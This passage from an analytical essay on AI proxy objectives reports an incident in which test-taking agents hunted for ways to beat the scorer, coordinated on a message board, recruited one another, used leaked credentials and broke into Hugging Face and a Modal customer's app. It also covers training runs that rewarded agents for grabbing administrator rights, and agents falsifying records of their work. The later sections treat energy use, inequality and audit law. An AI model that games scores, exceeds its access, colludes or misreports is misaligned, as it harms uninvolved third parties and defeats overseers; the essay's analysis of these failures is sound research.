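The agents didn't need to attack anyone to pass. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the same findings, reports that within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task, because they could calculate the flags without breaking into the targets. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they concluded that a second program would inspect the record of their work and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but the agents spent days trying to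 get past one, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

The theorems in earlier sections assume that a system maximises the proxy its designers wrote. These agents instead worked towards their own guess at the proxy. Their guess was closer to the true objective than the real score was, because it included a requirement to use the specified flaw. They couldn't meet this stricter standard honestly, so they looked for more elaborate ways to cheat. If they had known how crude the real score was, they might have submitted the flags they had calculated and stopped, but nobody has tested this.

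Some agents put informing the others ahead of their own score, running experiments that risked failing their own task. One coordinating agent assigned "recruiters" to persuade agents with little budget left to take such risks. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. The agents joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. OpenAI trains its models to collaborate through an official tool and thinks this habit carried over to the message board.

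### Were they looking for answers?

The published accounts disagree about what the agents were looking for on Hugging Face. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they were searching its datasets for answers that would let them pass. OpenAI's technical report also describes an attempt to find solutions. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents inferred that the site might host reference solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

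Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. They treated records of other attempts at the test as a possible source of clues. Many agents were already confident that their own task had no solution, so an answer key would have helped them little.

This reading seems the best supported, because Wijk and colleagues analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, whereas Hugging Face had to infer a purpose from what the agents did on its servers. But OpenAI had the transcripts too, and 700 agents may not all have had the same purpose. The behaviour counts as reward hacking either way, but the difference matters for prevention, because locking away the answers would do little to stop an agent looking for the scoring rules.

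The investigation had serious limits, most of which Wijk and colleagues acknowledged. Because the transcripts were so long, they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and they can't rule out that it misled them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done, although every falsification they found was a small, obvious test.

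OpenAI chose the period they could examine and had the right to remove non-public information. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report.

### What training had rewarded

A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to rewards that the models received earlier. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library by testing inputs against a hidden copy. The agent found a way to reach the hidden copy, submitted that copy as its own work and received the reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the page offered no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed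 the time and also received the reward.

Each reward made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the prototype and found that agents had probed systems outside their task more often as training went on.

During the test, agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. This fits the experiments in which more optimisation power made a flawed proxy more harmful. But an agent that works longer also has more time to find the board, and OpenAI didn't assign budgets in order to separate these effects. The findings about training come only from OpenAI, because the outside investigators had agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose.

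The flawed test also wasted computing power. Agents could spend days on tasks that had no solution, and the score gave them no reason to stop. The amount wasted is not public because OpenAI withheld details of the agents' budgets as intellectual property.

### Who bore the cost

OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets for the site, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets. Hugging Face later said that the only customer content involved was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym or a similar test.

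The agents also used login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally left exposed online. They stored files in someone's account at a company that OpenAI doesn't name, and they took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing provider, to use as a base.

None of these people or companies helped set the test, so their losses are externalities. Hugging Face also had to discover the intrusion itself, and it shut the agents out on 13 July, six days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side.

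There is no public estimate of what the damage cost. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reports that Hugging Face asked for $100mn of computing power and full records of what the agents did, and that OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July. The sum is an opening demand, so it isn't good evidence of the attack's cost.

The case provides no evidence about inequality either. The losses fell on whoever held something the agents identified as possibly useful or had left a password where the agents could find it, with no sign that poorer people lost more.

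### How many incidents stay private

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The combination looks less rare given OpenAI's own report that, in May, agents in training had already met tasks that depended on files they couldn't reach, and some had left one another notes asking for help.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators about more than 80. No court has tested these claims, and an incident is not necessarily a successful attack. If the figures are correct, about two-thirds of the company's incidents were missing from the public record. Using published cases to estimate how often such failures happen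 would therefore partly measure how much companies choose to disclose. The estimate would also require knowing how many tests and training runs took place without incident.

In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint, but it also suggests that the problem isn't confined to OpenAI.

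### Meta's token leaderboard

At Meta, employees rather than AI agents optimised the proxy. One employee built an intranet ranking of staff by how many tokens they used, and called it "Claudeonomics" after Anthropic's model. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that the ranking covered more than 85,000 employees, displayed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend".

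Meta employees used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the top user used 281 billion, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*. Some employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals, the article reports.

All of this comes from one April 2026 article in The Information, a technology news site. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes the article as saying that the ranking drew on company data. Outsiders can't see that data, so the many outlets that repeated the figures didn't independently confirm them. The figures also don't measure how many employees padded their totals or what share of the 60 trillion tokens was padding. Meta reportedly shut the leaderboard down soon after the article appeared.

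If the figures are accurate, the average employee used about 24 million tokens a day. The top user averaged more than 100,000 tokens a second, day and night, which is far more than anyone could read. Near the top, the ranking must have measured how many agents a person could keep running at once, regardless of whether anyone needed the agents' work.

The energy used is hard to estimate because models use much less energy to read a token than to write one. If models had written every token at the 0.312 joules that Chung and colleagues measured for one mid-sized model in problem solving, the month's total would be about 5 gigawatt-hours, or roughly 0.01 per cent of the electricity the world's data centres use in a month. Larger models could use more per token, but the energy use behind one company's leaderboard is still a tiny part of the global total. The waste would matter more if many employers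 ranked their staff by token count.

Leaving an agent running when it isn't needed is similar to a chatbot padding its answers, but the employees' behaviour is little evidence about whether AI systems are hard to align. The employees knew what useful work looked like, and some of them chose to pursue a higher ranking instead.

### Can a usage target help people learn?

A company that wants its staff to learn a new tool can reasonably count tokens, because use is easier to measure than learning and people rarely get good at something they never try. Someone who starts by using an agent for trivial jobs may later find valuable ones, which could justify some wasted tokens. The Decoder describes the titles as a way to get employees to work AI into their daily routines.

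Some executives go further and treat spending on tokens as a sign of productivity. Jensen Huang heads Nvidia, which sells the processors that produce tokens. The website Vucense quotes him as saying that he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer paid $500,000 a year wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens.

The argument from learning is strongest for people who hardly use the tools, because for them a higher count probably means more practice. It is much weaker for someone who already runs agents all day, since leaving another one on overnight teaches them almost nothing. Yet a ranking that displays 250 people out of 85,000 gives the strongest incentive to those already near the top. An employee who has never opened the tool, like the pupil far below the pass mark, has little chance of being counted and little reason to try. A modest minimum, such as using the tool on one real task a week,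 would suit the stated purpose better, and nobody could gain by exceeding it.

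## Projections: inequality and resource use as AI grows

There are several arguments that AI will worsen inequality and use more resources as it spreads. Most would still hold if every AI system had a well-specified objective. They may be good evidence that these harms are coming, but they are much weaker evidence that misspecified proxies will cause them.

### Institutions that no longer need people

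Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of society without any AI system rebelling or suddenly failing. Their argument is roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
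3. AI will replace much of that work, because organisations that refuse to use it will lose out to those that do.
4. Institutions that depend less on people will serve them less.
5. Where institutions already reward harmful outcomes, AI systems will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
6. Trouble in one institution spreads to others, as when a company uses its wealth to influence laws.

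They conclude that people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events.

A government that relies on income tax has a financial reason to keep its people educated and productive. If most of its revenue came from AI companies' profits, that reason would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which are funded largely by oil or similar income and depend less on their citizens. The government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer relied on them for revenue.

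Inequality and resource use are also linked in this argument, because AI-run businesses might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Necessities could then become unaffordable even while the economy as a whole grew richer.

Very little of this requires a misspecified objective. Kulveit and colleagues point out that society can drift away from what people want even when each AI system correctly follows its instructions. A proxy matters mainly in the fifth premise, where it is the institution's proxy rather than the AI system's. Profit, for instance, is a rough proxy for how much a company benefits its customers.

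The fourth premise seems the easiest to dispute. Most retired people do no paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, presumably because they vote. Norway is still a democracy despite its large oil income, though it was one before it found the oil. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that even these governments need people to staff the police, the army and the civil service, and that AI may remove this need too. No state has ever been able to do without its people's labour, so we have no historical evidence of how long political rights would last if one could.

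### Growth as the objective

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, trace the problem to the economy's goal of growth. They argue that the present economy rewards growth even when it harms people or the environment, that companies develop AI to earn those rewards, and that advanced AI could make growth much faster. They add that it is hard to increase output without using more energy and materials, and conclude that social, environmental and catastrophic risks will increase together. These risks can also worsen one another, for example when AI-generated misinformation weakens the institutions that oversee safety.

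This is closer to the claim about proxies, because gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces, is a poor measure of welfare. But O'Neill and colleagues also say that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost any intellectual task a person can, would learn to pursue exponential growth if it were built in such an economy. This doesn't follow, because developers train their systems on ratings, tests and completed tasks, not on GDP. A company that wants to grow may well choose engagement as its proxy, but that connection between growth and training is indirect, and O'Neill and colleagues don't test it.

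The projected environmental effects depend heavily on how much economic growth AI causes. The studies that O'Neill and colleagues compare range from a few per cent of extra GDP over a decade to explosive growth, with human extinction as a further possibility. The IEA expects a modest effect, with AI-driven growth raising global energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4 per cent, because most of the growth would be in knowledge-intensive services in rich countries, where extra output takes relatively little energy. It expects energy policy and technology to matter much more. The IEA and O'Neill and colleagues disagree mostly about how capable AI will become. The IEA's estimate adds up productivity gains task by task, so it doesn't address the explosive growth that worries O'Neill and colleagues.

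### How much electricity data centres may use

In April 2025 the IEA projected that data centres would use about 945 TWh of electricity in 2030, just under 3 per cent of the world's total and more than twice their use in 2024. This projection, the Base Case in the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, relies mainly on the industry's own forecasts of server shipments. Three other cases use different assumptions, and their projections for 2035 differ widely.

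| Case | Main assumption | Electricity use in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption of AI and fewer supply problems | Over 1,700 TWh |
| Base | Adoption and supply broadly as the industry expects | About 1,200 TWh |
| High Efficiency | The same services with less electricity | About 970 TWh |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption and local bottlenecks | About 700 TWh |

(The Base figure follows from the IEA's statement that Lift-Off is around 45 per cent higher.)

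The IEA's projection for data centres' electricity use in 2030 has changed little since its 2025 report. The agency raised it to 950 TWh in its 2026 update and expects AI-focused data centres to triple their use between 2025 and 2030. *The IEA Weighs in*, by the blogger currentclimatedp, who peer-reviewed the 2025 report, notes that the only significant revision was a lower near-term projection in the Lift-Off case, because of physical limits on construction. In November 2026 the IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook* projected 1,000 TWh in a scenario based on governments' existing and announced policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Shortages of memory chips, chip packaging and power equipment limit the projected growth.

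In the same outlook, data centres' carbon dioxide emissions rise by 70 per cent by 2030 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). Emissions would therefore grow more slowly than electricity use. The sources of power differ widely between countries. According to Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion*, coal will supply around half the electricity for China's AI data centres in 2030 and gas about 60 per cent in the United States, while renewables will supply nearly 70 per cent of data centres' electricity in the European Union. People living near power stations in China and the United States may therefore breathe in more of the resulting pollution.

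The evidence that household bills will rise is weaker. The IEA has found no consistent link between data centre growth and electricity prices, according to TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*.

The IEA's cases vary adoption, efficiency and supply, but not what AI systems optimise, so they can't show how much of the 1,000 TWh better objectives would save. In the High Efficiency Case, the IEA also assumes that people use the same amount of AI when each use takes less electricity. If a 15 per cent saving per use led people to use AI 18 per cent more, total electricity use would not fall.

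### The rebound effect

Suppose people give an AI system 100 tasks a day, and each task uses 2 units of energy. If the energy per task halves and the number of tasks triples, as in the earlier example, daily energy use rises from 200 units to 300.

It is tempting to conclude that the improvement increased energy use, but this depends on what would have happened without it. Economists measure the rebound as the share of the expected saving that extra use cancels:

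rebound = energy for the extra tasks that the improvement caused ÷ saving expected without those tasks.

If people would otherwise have stayed at 100 tasks, the expected saving was 100 units, but the improvement led to 200 extra tasks, which used 200 units. The rebound is 200 per cent, and the improvement increased energy use. Economists call this backfire, or the Jevons paradox, after the economist who described it for coal in the nineteenth century. If people would have reached 200 tasks anyway, perhaps because the models got better, they would have used 400 units without the improvement. The expected saving was then 200 units, and the 100 extra tasks cancelled half of it, so the rebound is 50 per cent. Energy use still rose from 200 to 300 units, but without the improvement it would have risen to 400.

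The recent figures for AI leave this question open. The IEA reports that energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, while AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025. If those data centres ran only one unchanging kind of task, the number of tasks would have grown about fifteenfold, but the major providers reported only three times as many active users. The rest of the growth could come from more tasks per user, training, or agents and video, which use far more energy than a short text answer.

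O'Neill and colleagues expect the scale of economic activity to outweigh any savings from efficiency. Agents that make thousands of calls to a model support this view, because they would probably have been too expensive at the old cost per call, so efficiency helped to create a new use. But O'Neill and colleagues assert this rebound without measuring it. The IEA also gives a counterexample from the early 2010s, when efficiency gains offset most of the growth in data centre use. In its Headwinds Case, the IEA assumes that something similar will happen again.

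The shortage of chips may matter more than either argument for the next few years. If customers want more computing than existing processors can supply, a company that makes its model twice as efficient will use the spare processors for other work, and its data centres will use about as much electricity as before. The rebound is then close to 100 per cent, and it should weaken once supply catches up with demand.

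A rebound can happen without a bad proxy, since people may want more of something that has become cheaper, but it still limits what better proxies can achieve. A developer who stops a chatbot from padding its answers saves energy on each answer, but may then use the saving to serve more requests. In that case, the electricity produces more useful answers, but the power station burns as much gas as before.

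### Wages and the owners of capital

Workers have received around 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Most of the rest goes to the owners of capital, such as buildings, machines and software. In a simple model of how AI could change this split, production consists of many tasks, each task accounts for the same share of spending, and people do 60 per cent of them. If output is 100, workers earn 60 and owners earn 40.

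Now suppose AI takes over half of the workers' tasks, so that their share falls to 30 per cent. The effect on wages depends on how much output grows:

| Output | Total wages | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (before AI) | 60 | 40 |
| 150 | 45 | 105 |
| 200 | 60 | 140 |
| 300 | 90 | 210 |

Wages can rise even as workers' share falls, but this gets harder as automation continues. Once people do only 1 per cent of the tasks, output has to reach 60 times its original level just to keep total wages at 60. Kulveit and colleagues present a similar path, inspired by scenarios that economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh published in 2024. In their path, the share of tasks that AI can't do falls to zero in a fixed time, and wages grow at first but collapse before automation is complete. This could happen if AI can eventually do everything, an assumption that economists dispute.

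O'Neill and colleagues report that many forecasters expect new jobs to replace the old ones, as happened after the Industrial Revolution. The most cautious study they cite predicts that AI will barely affect global output or employment but will increase inequality between countries. They also note that macroeconomic models of AI focus mainly on automation and leave out its wider environmental and social effects, so projections of inequality and of resource use mostly come from separate models with different assumptions.

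A falling labour share widens inequality only because some people own much more capital than others. If everyone owned an equal share of the AI companies, the owners' income in the table would go to everyone equally. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that capital ownership or state payments could keep people well off after they lose their wages.

The employer wants cheaper production and the AI system provides it, so the objective is not misspecified. In the terms of the earlier discussion of Mark's social network, this is a conflict of interest. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whom O'Neill and colleagues quote, expects AI to make a few people much richer and most people poorer, and he blames capitalism, not AI.

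A bad proxy could still make the outcome worse than the model predicts. Suppose companies replace their support staff with agents that close complaints without resolving them. Measured output might triple while real output only doubles. In the table, real wages would then be 60 instead of 90, so workers would lose their entire gain. In competitive markets, customers might notice and go elsewhere, which would limit the damage. The damage would be greater where people have no alternative, as with a benefits office.

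### Could better models need less exact objectives?

Someone who tells a competent assistant to reduce congestion doesn't need to add that drivers must still get home. The larger networks that kept a car waiting on the ramp had learned only from their reward and had no other information about what people want. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of text that contains such information. Marklund and colleagues' bound on how much information a safe objective needs assumes that the designers supply all of it in the objective. If the model already has most of that information, a short instruction might be enough to identify the right goal. On this view, exact specification becomes less necessary as models become more capable, which is consistent with the low cheating rates of some of the strongest recent models.

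A model can understand what people want without acting on it. The models METR tested cheated even though they understood that users didn't want them to. Developers also still need a score to train with, and if cheating raises that score, a model can learn to cheat even if it understands the instructions perfectly.

Success would also leave conflicts of interest untouched. An employer who wants to cut wages doesn't become more generous because the software understands him.

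### Energy savings in the rest of the economy

The case for optimism about energy is that AI could save more in factories, buildings and power grids than data centres use. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or 3 per cent of the world's final energy consumption. That is about 3,600 TWh, three times what data centres would use in the Base Case and twice the figure in Lift-Off. On these figures, even if chatbots wasted a large amount of energy, it would be small compared with what AI as a whole could save.

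However, the 13 exajoules is a potential saving that depends on removing barriers to adoption, whereas companies are already building the data centres. Energy companies say a lack of digital skills is the largest obstacle. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that the energy sector is struggling to adopt these tools fast enough to keep pace with the data centre boom. Extra economic growth could also cancel the saving, since the IEA estimates that it could add 1 to 4 per cent to energy demand, which is about the same amount. Industry can also lose some of its savings, because a factory with lower energy costs may produce more.

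Comparing the totals also treats AI as something society must accept or reject as a whole. A factory can use a program to adjust its furnaces without anyone running a chatbot that pads its answers, so the savings from one don't justify the waste in the other. O'Neill and colleagues make a related complaint that over 80 per cent of studies describe AI's environmental effects as positive, but most examine particular applications and leave out wider effects on the economy.

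### "Distorted intelligence"

The economist Daron Acemoglu, a 2024 Nobel laureate, accepts that AI systems are pursuing bad proxies but doesn't think capability is the problem. In The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, he blames developers for training models on narrow measures such as user approval, engagement, task completion and test scores. He suspects that each round of training adds a skill by adjusting the whole model, and so unpredictably distorts its behaviour elsewhere. He compares the result to a car with an impressive engine and faulty steering and brakes.

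Acemoglu also asks whose objectives the models should serve, since the leaders of AI companies have different interests from American workers or people in poor countries. He therefore treats rogue AI and the wider question of whom AI benefits as separate problems that need different responses. To remedy distorted intelligence, he proposes using models for narrow purposes, such as legal work, with simpler measures that suit each purpose and are harder to game.

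The attack on Hugging Face partly supports him, because the agents were chasing a passing score on tasks that were often impossible. But weaker agents with the same score couldn't have broken in, so capability did contribute to the harm. The cheating rates are awkward for him as well. If each round of training made models more brittle, the newest ones should cheat more, and several of them cheat much less than their rivals. (They might still be brittle in ways that those tests don't measure.)

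His proposal for simpler measures also conflicts with the theory of unmentioned attributes, since a simpler score usually leaves more out. His other proposal, restricting models to narrow tasks, seems more promising. A model that can only draft contracts has fewer ways to harm whatever its score omits, but it can still put lawyers out of work.

### What would distinguish these views

Many of these views are compatible with the same headline figures. Data centres could use 1,000 TWh in 2030 because their software is wasteful or because people want that much AI, and workers' share of income could fall under perfect objectives or terrible ones. More specific observations over the next few years would be more informative:

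- *Rebound.* Researchers could compare services whose cost per task has fallen sharply with similar services whose cost hasn't. If use more than doubles each time cost halves, even after the chip shortage ends, the rebound is as strong as O'Neill and colleagues fear. If use responds weakly, efficiency really does save energy.
- *Disempowerment.* Ordinary automation models also predict a falling labour share. Kulveit and colleagues add that governments will become less responsive as their revenue shifts from wages to AI profits. If such governments keep funding schools and respecting elections as well as others do, the fourth premise looks wrong.
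- *Inferring intent.* Developers could train successive models with the same deliberately flawed reward. If better models need less exact objectives, each generation should exploit the flaw less often, including when nobody appears to be checking.
- *Distorted intelligence.* Acemoglu's explanation implies that a model trained for one purpose should misbehave less than an equally capable model trained on many measures. If both misbehave equally, and more as they improve, capability deserves more of the blame.
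- *Energy savings.* Factories and grids that adopt AI should use less energy in total than similar ones that don't, after counting any extra production.

To find out whether bad proxies widen inequality, a company would have to correct an objective while keeping the model's capability the same, then check whether the gap between its richer and poorer users narrows. If it does, the proxy was part of the cause. Repeating the comparison with stronger models would show whether the proxy's contribution grows with capability.

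## Governance: finding the divergence

Somebody has to notice that a proxy diverges from the true objective before anyone can correct it. The operator's staff usually have the data to notice this, but the people who are losing out usually don't. Several methods and laws are meant to narrow this gap in access, and they differ in what evidence they require and who gets to see it.

### Auditing a target variable

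*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) describes a check that an organisation can run on its own software. The organisation lists every algorithm it uses and writes down each one's actual target (the variable it predicts) and ideal target (the information that would best guide the decision). It then considers whether the gap between the two is likely to hurt any group. Identifying the actual target can take some investigation. In the playbook's example, staff at a health system describe their software as a "risk engine", and only the developer's promotional material states that it predicts next year's costs.

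A hypothetical job-matching service can email each vacancy to a limited number of people. It picks those most likely to click, because clicks arrive within minutes and hires take months. Ideally, it would pick those most likely to get a job because of the email. Some users have broadband at home, while others pay for mobile data by the megabyte and click only on vacancies they seriously intend to apply for. The table shows the results per 1,000 emails.

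| Predicted chance of a click | Clicks, broadband users | Clicks, pay-as-you-go users | Hires, broadband users | Hires, pay-as-you-go users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 100 | 5 | 10 |
| 20% | 200 | 200 | 10 | 20 |
| 30% | 300 | 300 | 15 | 30 |

An ordinary accuracy check, which compares predictions with clicks, shows no problem for either group. The problem appears only when the auditor compares hires. A pay-as-you-go user with a 10 per cent chance of clicking is as likely to get a job from an email as a broadband user with a 20 per cent chance. If the service emails only people with at least a 20 per cent chance of clicking, it tells the broadband user about the vacancy but not the pay-as-you-go user. The hospital program that ranked patients by cost failed in the same way.

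No automated test would have found this, because somebody first had to write down that the service exists to get people jobs. Obermeyer and colleagues say that in their experience, programs built for the wrong target are far more common than programs built for the right target that miss it for some groups.

The service could retrain its program to predict hires, but hires are also a proxy. If employers unfairly reject some applicants, hires will understate how suitable those applicants are. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore recommend comparing several measures, which here might include interviews and whether people still have the job six months later. The first row of the table also presents a practical difficulty, because the service doesn't normally email people below the cut-off. It would have to email some of them to learn how many would get jobs.

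The right comparison also depends on the decision. In an emergency department, a quick first look at a patient uses relatively few resources, so an auditor should worry most about critical cases that the software misses. Places in a care programme are scarce, so giving one to someone who doesn't need it deprives a patient who does.

An organisation may not know which group each person belongs to. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest estimating race from surnames and addresses, or linking addresses to neighbourhood incomes. Such estimates work better for group averages than for individuals, but group averages are usually enough for an audit. A harder problem is that the organisation audits itself and can keep the result private. The audit also doesn't cover energy or water unless somebody includes them in the ideal target.

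### Recording what a system optimises

An audit describes a system at one time, so it would miss a later redesign of the job service's emails that doubled clicks without increasing applications. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that developers keep revising as a system and its uses change. In it, they record what the system optimises, why they chose that objective over the alternatives, what they expect the system to do, and what evidence would count against their assumptions.

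For example, the job service's developers might write that they use clicks because about one click in twenty leads to a job, and that they will reconsider if this rate halves or differs much between groups. The redesign would halve the rate, so they would have to reconsider. Without the written commitment, they might see clicks rising and conclude that the redesign had worked.

Most existing documentation describes a dataset or a finished model. Gilbert and colleagues argue that this misses the feedback that occurs when a system in use changes the behaviour that produces its next data. They give the example of Los Gatos, a Californian town where routing software sent drivers along a short cut that couldn't handle the traffic. A description of the software's predictions on the day of release would not have covered the congestion on residents' roads. Their sample reports cover Meta's BlenderBot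 3 chatbot, a film recommender and a traffic controller, among others.

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), an earlier policy paper, presents Reward Reports as a tool for regulators as well as designers. But writing one is voluntary, and readers depend on what the developers choose to include. A developer could accurately report that a chatbot optimises its users' ratings without mentioning that poorer students have stopped hearing about grants. The detectors that Pan and colleagues tested, by contrast, can flag behaviour that nobody predicted but can't identify the objective that caused it.

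### What European law makes companies disclose

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year these companies must assess "systemic risks", which include harm to public debate, to people's well-being and to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. They must consider how their recommender systems contribute to these risks. They must also pay for an independent audit and publish the results, though they can remove confidential material.

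The Act also requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. A user might learn from this that a feed is based partly on predicted replies, but not that predicted replies can count far more than predicted likes.

Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator have been able to request a platform's internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. Epstein and colleagues suspected that angry replies skewed X's feed but had little data on individual users' engagement. With internal data on European users, a researcher could test that explanation properly. Platforms may not cooperate, however. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X partly for failing to give researchers access to data that was already public.

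The EU AI Act is the relevant law for resource use. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to document, among other things, what a model is designed to optimise for and its known or estimated energy consumption. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Developers supply these documents to regulators on request, so customers and researchers don't normally see them. A single energy figure for a model also wouldn't reveal padding, which depends on the answers the model writes in use.

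Separate EU rules cover data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment. Since 2024, their operators have had to report energy use, water use and other figures. The public can see totals but not the results for each facility. Because operators report both water and energy, officials can see when a facility improves its efficiency ratio by using more water. The figures don't separate the resources used to generate unnecessary chatbot text from those used for other computing, such as email.

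### Audits and incident reports in Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the third American state, after California and New York, to regulate the safety of the most powerful AI models, and the first to require an annual independent audit of their developers (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as a move from asking companies to document their precautions to making them demonstrate that the precautions work. Nobody can yet judge whether the law, SB 315, succeeds, because it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits don't begin until 2028 (Latham & Watkins, 2026, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*).

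The audits have a narrow purpose. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that auditors check whether developers follow their own plans for managing catastrophic risk. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version the governor signed, defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. That definition excludes a reward model that slightly disadvantages millions of users and a chatbot that wastes electricity.

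The bill contains some sensible protections for the auditors. A developer and its auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. Auditors can see unredacted documents, while the public gets a redacted report. But the developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the three states' laws use the same basic definitions and thresholds, so much of what Illinois leaves out is probably missing from the other two. New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement, but negotiators later dropped it. DLA Piper (2026) describes a federal discussion draft that would have the government license auditors, and a Virginia law that orders a study of the idea.

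Incident reporting could reveal failures that no audit anticipated. The Illinois General Assembly's text gives a developer 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. Three of the four kinds of incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

It isn't clear that the attack on Hugging Face would have counted. The agents injured nobody, and it is debatable whether they met the test for deception. The 72 hours also begin only when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened. OpenAI noticed the problem only after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, so a reporting deadline is of little use without good monitoring.

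The bill exempts incident reports from freedom-of-information requests and gives legislators anonymised totals from 2029. Counts would improve because companies would be legally required to report every qualifying incident to the state, but this wouldn't help people outside government work out which objective had failed. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include serious harm to the environment and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers of the most powerful models must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office. But the definition still suits a single identifiable event better than a small loss repeated millions of times.

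### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City's Local Law 144 provides better evidence of how audit duties work in practice because it has been in force since July 2023. Employers must have certain automated hiring and promotion tools audited for bias, and notify candidates, before using them, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An independent auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, then divides each rate by the highest one. If a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, women have an impact ratio of 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, but one below 0.8 can draw scrutiny under the federal guideline on employment discrimination.

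For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for these audits as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Counting only the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city made little difference, with 14 reports and 12 notices.

The study can't establish how many of the about 95 per cent of employers without a posted audit broke the law. Some might not use such a tool. Others may have sent their notices by email, put their audit somewhere obscure, or had an audit done and decided not to publish it. Others may have concluded that their tool isn't covered, since the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different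 duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said it didn't apply to them.

The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below that. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Employers have a motive to withhold low ratios, since publishing one could help someone sue for discrimination.

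Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. They found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of them. An audit can report dozens of ratios, so this could be consistent with only nine ratios in 386 (2.3 per cent) being below 0.8. If each audit reported 30 ratios, and each ratio had an independent 2.3 per cent chance of being below 0.8, about half of all audits would contain at least one. The chances aren't really independent, so this calculation shows only that both results could be right.

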